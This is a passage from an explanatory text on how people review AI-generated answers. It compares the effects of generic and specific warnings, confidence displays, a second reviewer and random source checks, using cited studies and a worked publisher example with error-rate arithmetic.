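Checking a specification still takes judgement, but the specification is often much shorter than the program, so the reviewer can study it more carefully. Proof checking doesn't work for most ordinary writing. A proof checker could confirm that 1859 plus 10 is 1869, but not that digging began in 1859.

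### What warnings achieve

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. Such notices are easy to add, but they do little to make people check. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

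More specific warnings sometimes work. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to check its summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked its mathematics. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others said they didn't have time to check.

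A longer explanation of AI's limits may only make people more suspicious. Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Students who had first read about how ChatGPT works and where it fails accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. These figures correspond to a fall in d′ from about 0.7 to 0.4, although 36 students are too few to show whether the text made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

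Larger studies found a similar gap between distrusting AI and knowing when to distrust it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about risks lowered 500 people's trust in language models for health questions but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to rely on one. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which had 1,223 participants, a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information generally but didn't reliably reduce the influence of a particular misleading article, whereas correcting the article's claims did.

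The most promising warnings tell people where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The public also seems to prefer specific advice. In a survey of 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found that people disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check results and give feedback.

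An overseer can write such a warning from the errors found in the random sample. "Look up every date, because 12 of the last 200 answers had a wrong one" gives the reviewer a task, a reason to do it, and a way to know when it's done. If the dates matter enough, the overseer can make looking them up compulsory instead of relying on the warning.

### When displayed uncertainty helps

Some systems show how confident they are in an answer. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a message giving the AI system's confidence whenever it was unsure. This group did no better than people who saw only the system's suggestion and explanation.

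A confidence rating, like a confident tone, helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it marks 200 answers as uncertain. If those 200 include 70 of the errors, 35% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with about 4% of the others, so the reviewer knows where to start checking. The Apple model described earlier couldn't help reviewers this way because its confidence barely varied between answers.

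Even accurate marks add little if they only pick out answers the reviewer already doubted. They help most when they draw attention to errors that read well and don't contradict anything the reviewer knows. The overseer can test for this by counting how many errors in the random sample the system marked and how many the reviewer flagged.

It also helps if the mark shows which part of the answer is uncertain. Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting the words a model was unsure about changed people's behaviour in some experiments, though they think organisations are unlikely to do this in their own chatbots. A reviewer who sees "1879" highlighted knows what to look up, which they couldn't learn from a score of 70% for the whole answer. Neither a highlight nor a score justifies skipping a compulsory check on an answer that the system is sure about.

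### A second reviewer or a sample of source checks

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 AI answers, and 100 are wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers would not make any of its reviewers suspicious, for example because they give a false date and no reviewer knows the correct one. Each reviewer catches 75% of the other 80, or 60, and so misses 40 of the 100 wrong answers.

A second reviewer would reduce the 40 missed errors to 25, if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated except on the 20 errors that give nobody a cue. Both miss those 20, and both miss 25% of 25% of the other 80, or five. A third reviewer would reduce the total to about 21, and no number of similar reviewers could bring it below 20. Taking 40% of 40% gives 16 missed errors for two reviewers, which is too low because it assumes that all their misses are unrelated.

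Now suppose the first reviewer also flags 10% of the right answers, which leaves 850 unflagged answers, including the 40 missed errors. A second reviewer with the same catch and false-alarm rates spends three minutes reading each of the 850. Checking each of the second reviewer's flags against sources takes 12 minutes. Together, the reading and checking take about 62 hours and find 15 more errors.

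The publisher could instead spend those 62 hours checking a random 310 of the 850 unflagged answers against sources. If source checks find every error, this would also find about 15.

| Review | Errors missed | Missed errors that give no cue | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 20 | None |
| Two reviewers | 25 | 20 | 62 hours |
| One reviewer and 310 source checks | About 25 | About 13 | 62 hours |

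The two approaches find about the same number of errors, but a second reviewer could never have sensed about half of those found by the source checks. The publisher can also use the source checks to judge how well the review is working. Finding 15 errors in 310 answers suggests that between about 3% and 8% of the answers the reviewer passed were wrong. If most of the 15 are wrong dates, the publisher can look up every date in the remaining 540 answers, which takes much less time than checking those answers in full.

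The comparison depends on the assumed times. If checking a source took an hour, and so did checking each flag, a second reviewer would find more errors for the same money only if the items they flagged were much more likely to contain errors than items chosen at random.

In this example, each extra error would take about 9 hours to find with a second reviewer and about 21 hours with random checks. The second reviewer is faster because about 16% of the answers they flag are wrong, compared with 4.7% of a random sample.

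A second reviewer is more useful if they know different things from the first. A historian might recognise some false dates that two geographers would both miss. Their attitude to AI may also matter. Beck and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The second reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

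### Acting on a doubt or its absence

Of the 150 answers that the first reviewer flags, 40% are wrong, so a 12-minute check is worthwhile whenever an error would take more than 30 minutes to fix. The other 60% are correct, so the reviewer shouldn't reject or rewrite a flagged answer before somebody has checked it.

When the reviewer feels no doubt, the chance of an error is 4.7%, and the same check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about four and a quarter hours. The publisher can reasonably let such an answer through if a mistake would be quick to fix. If the answer is going into a printed textbook, someone should look up the canal's opening date even though nobody has questioned it.
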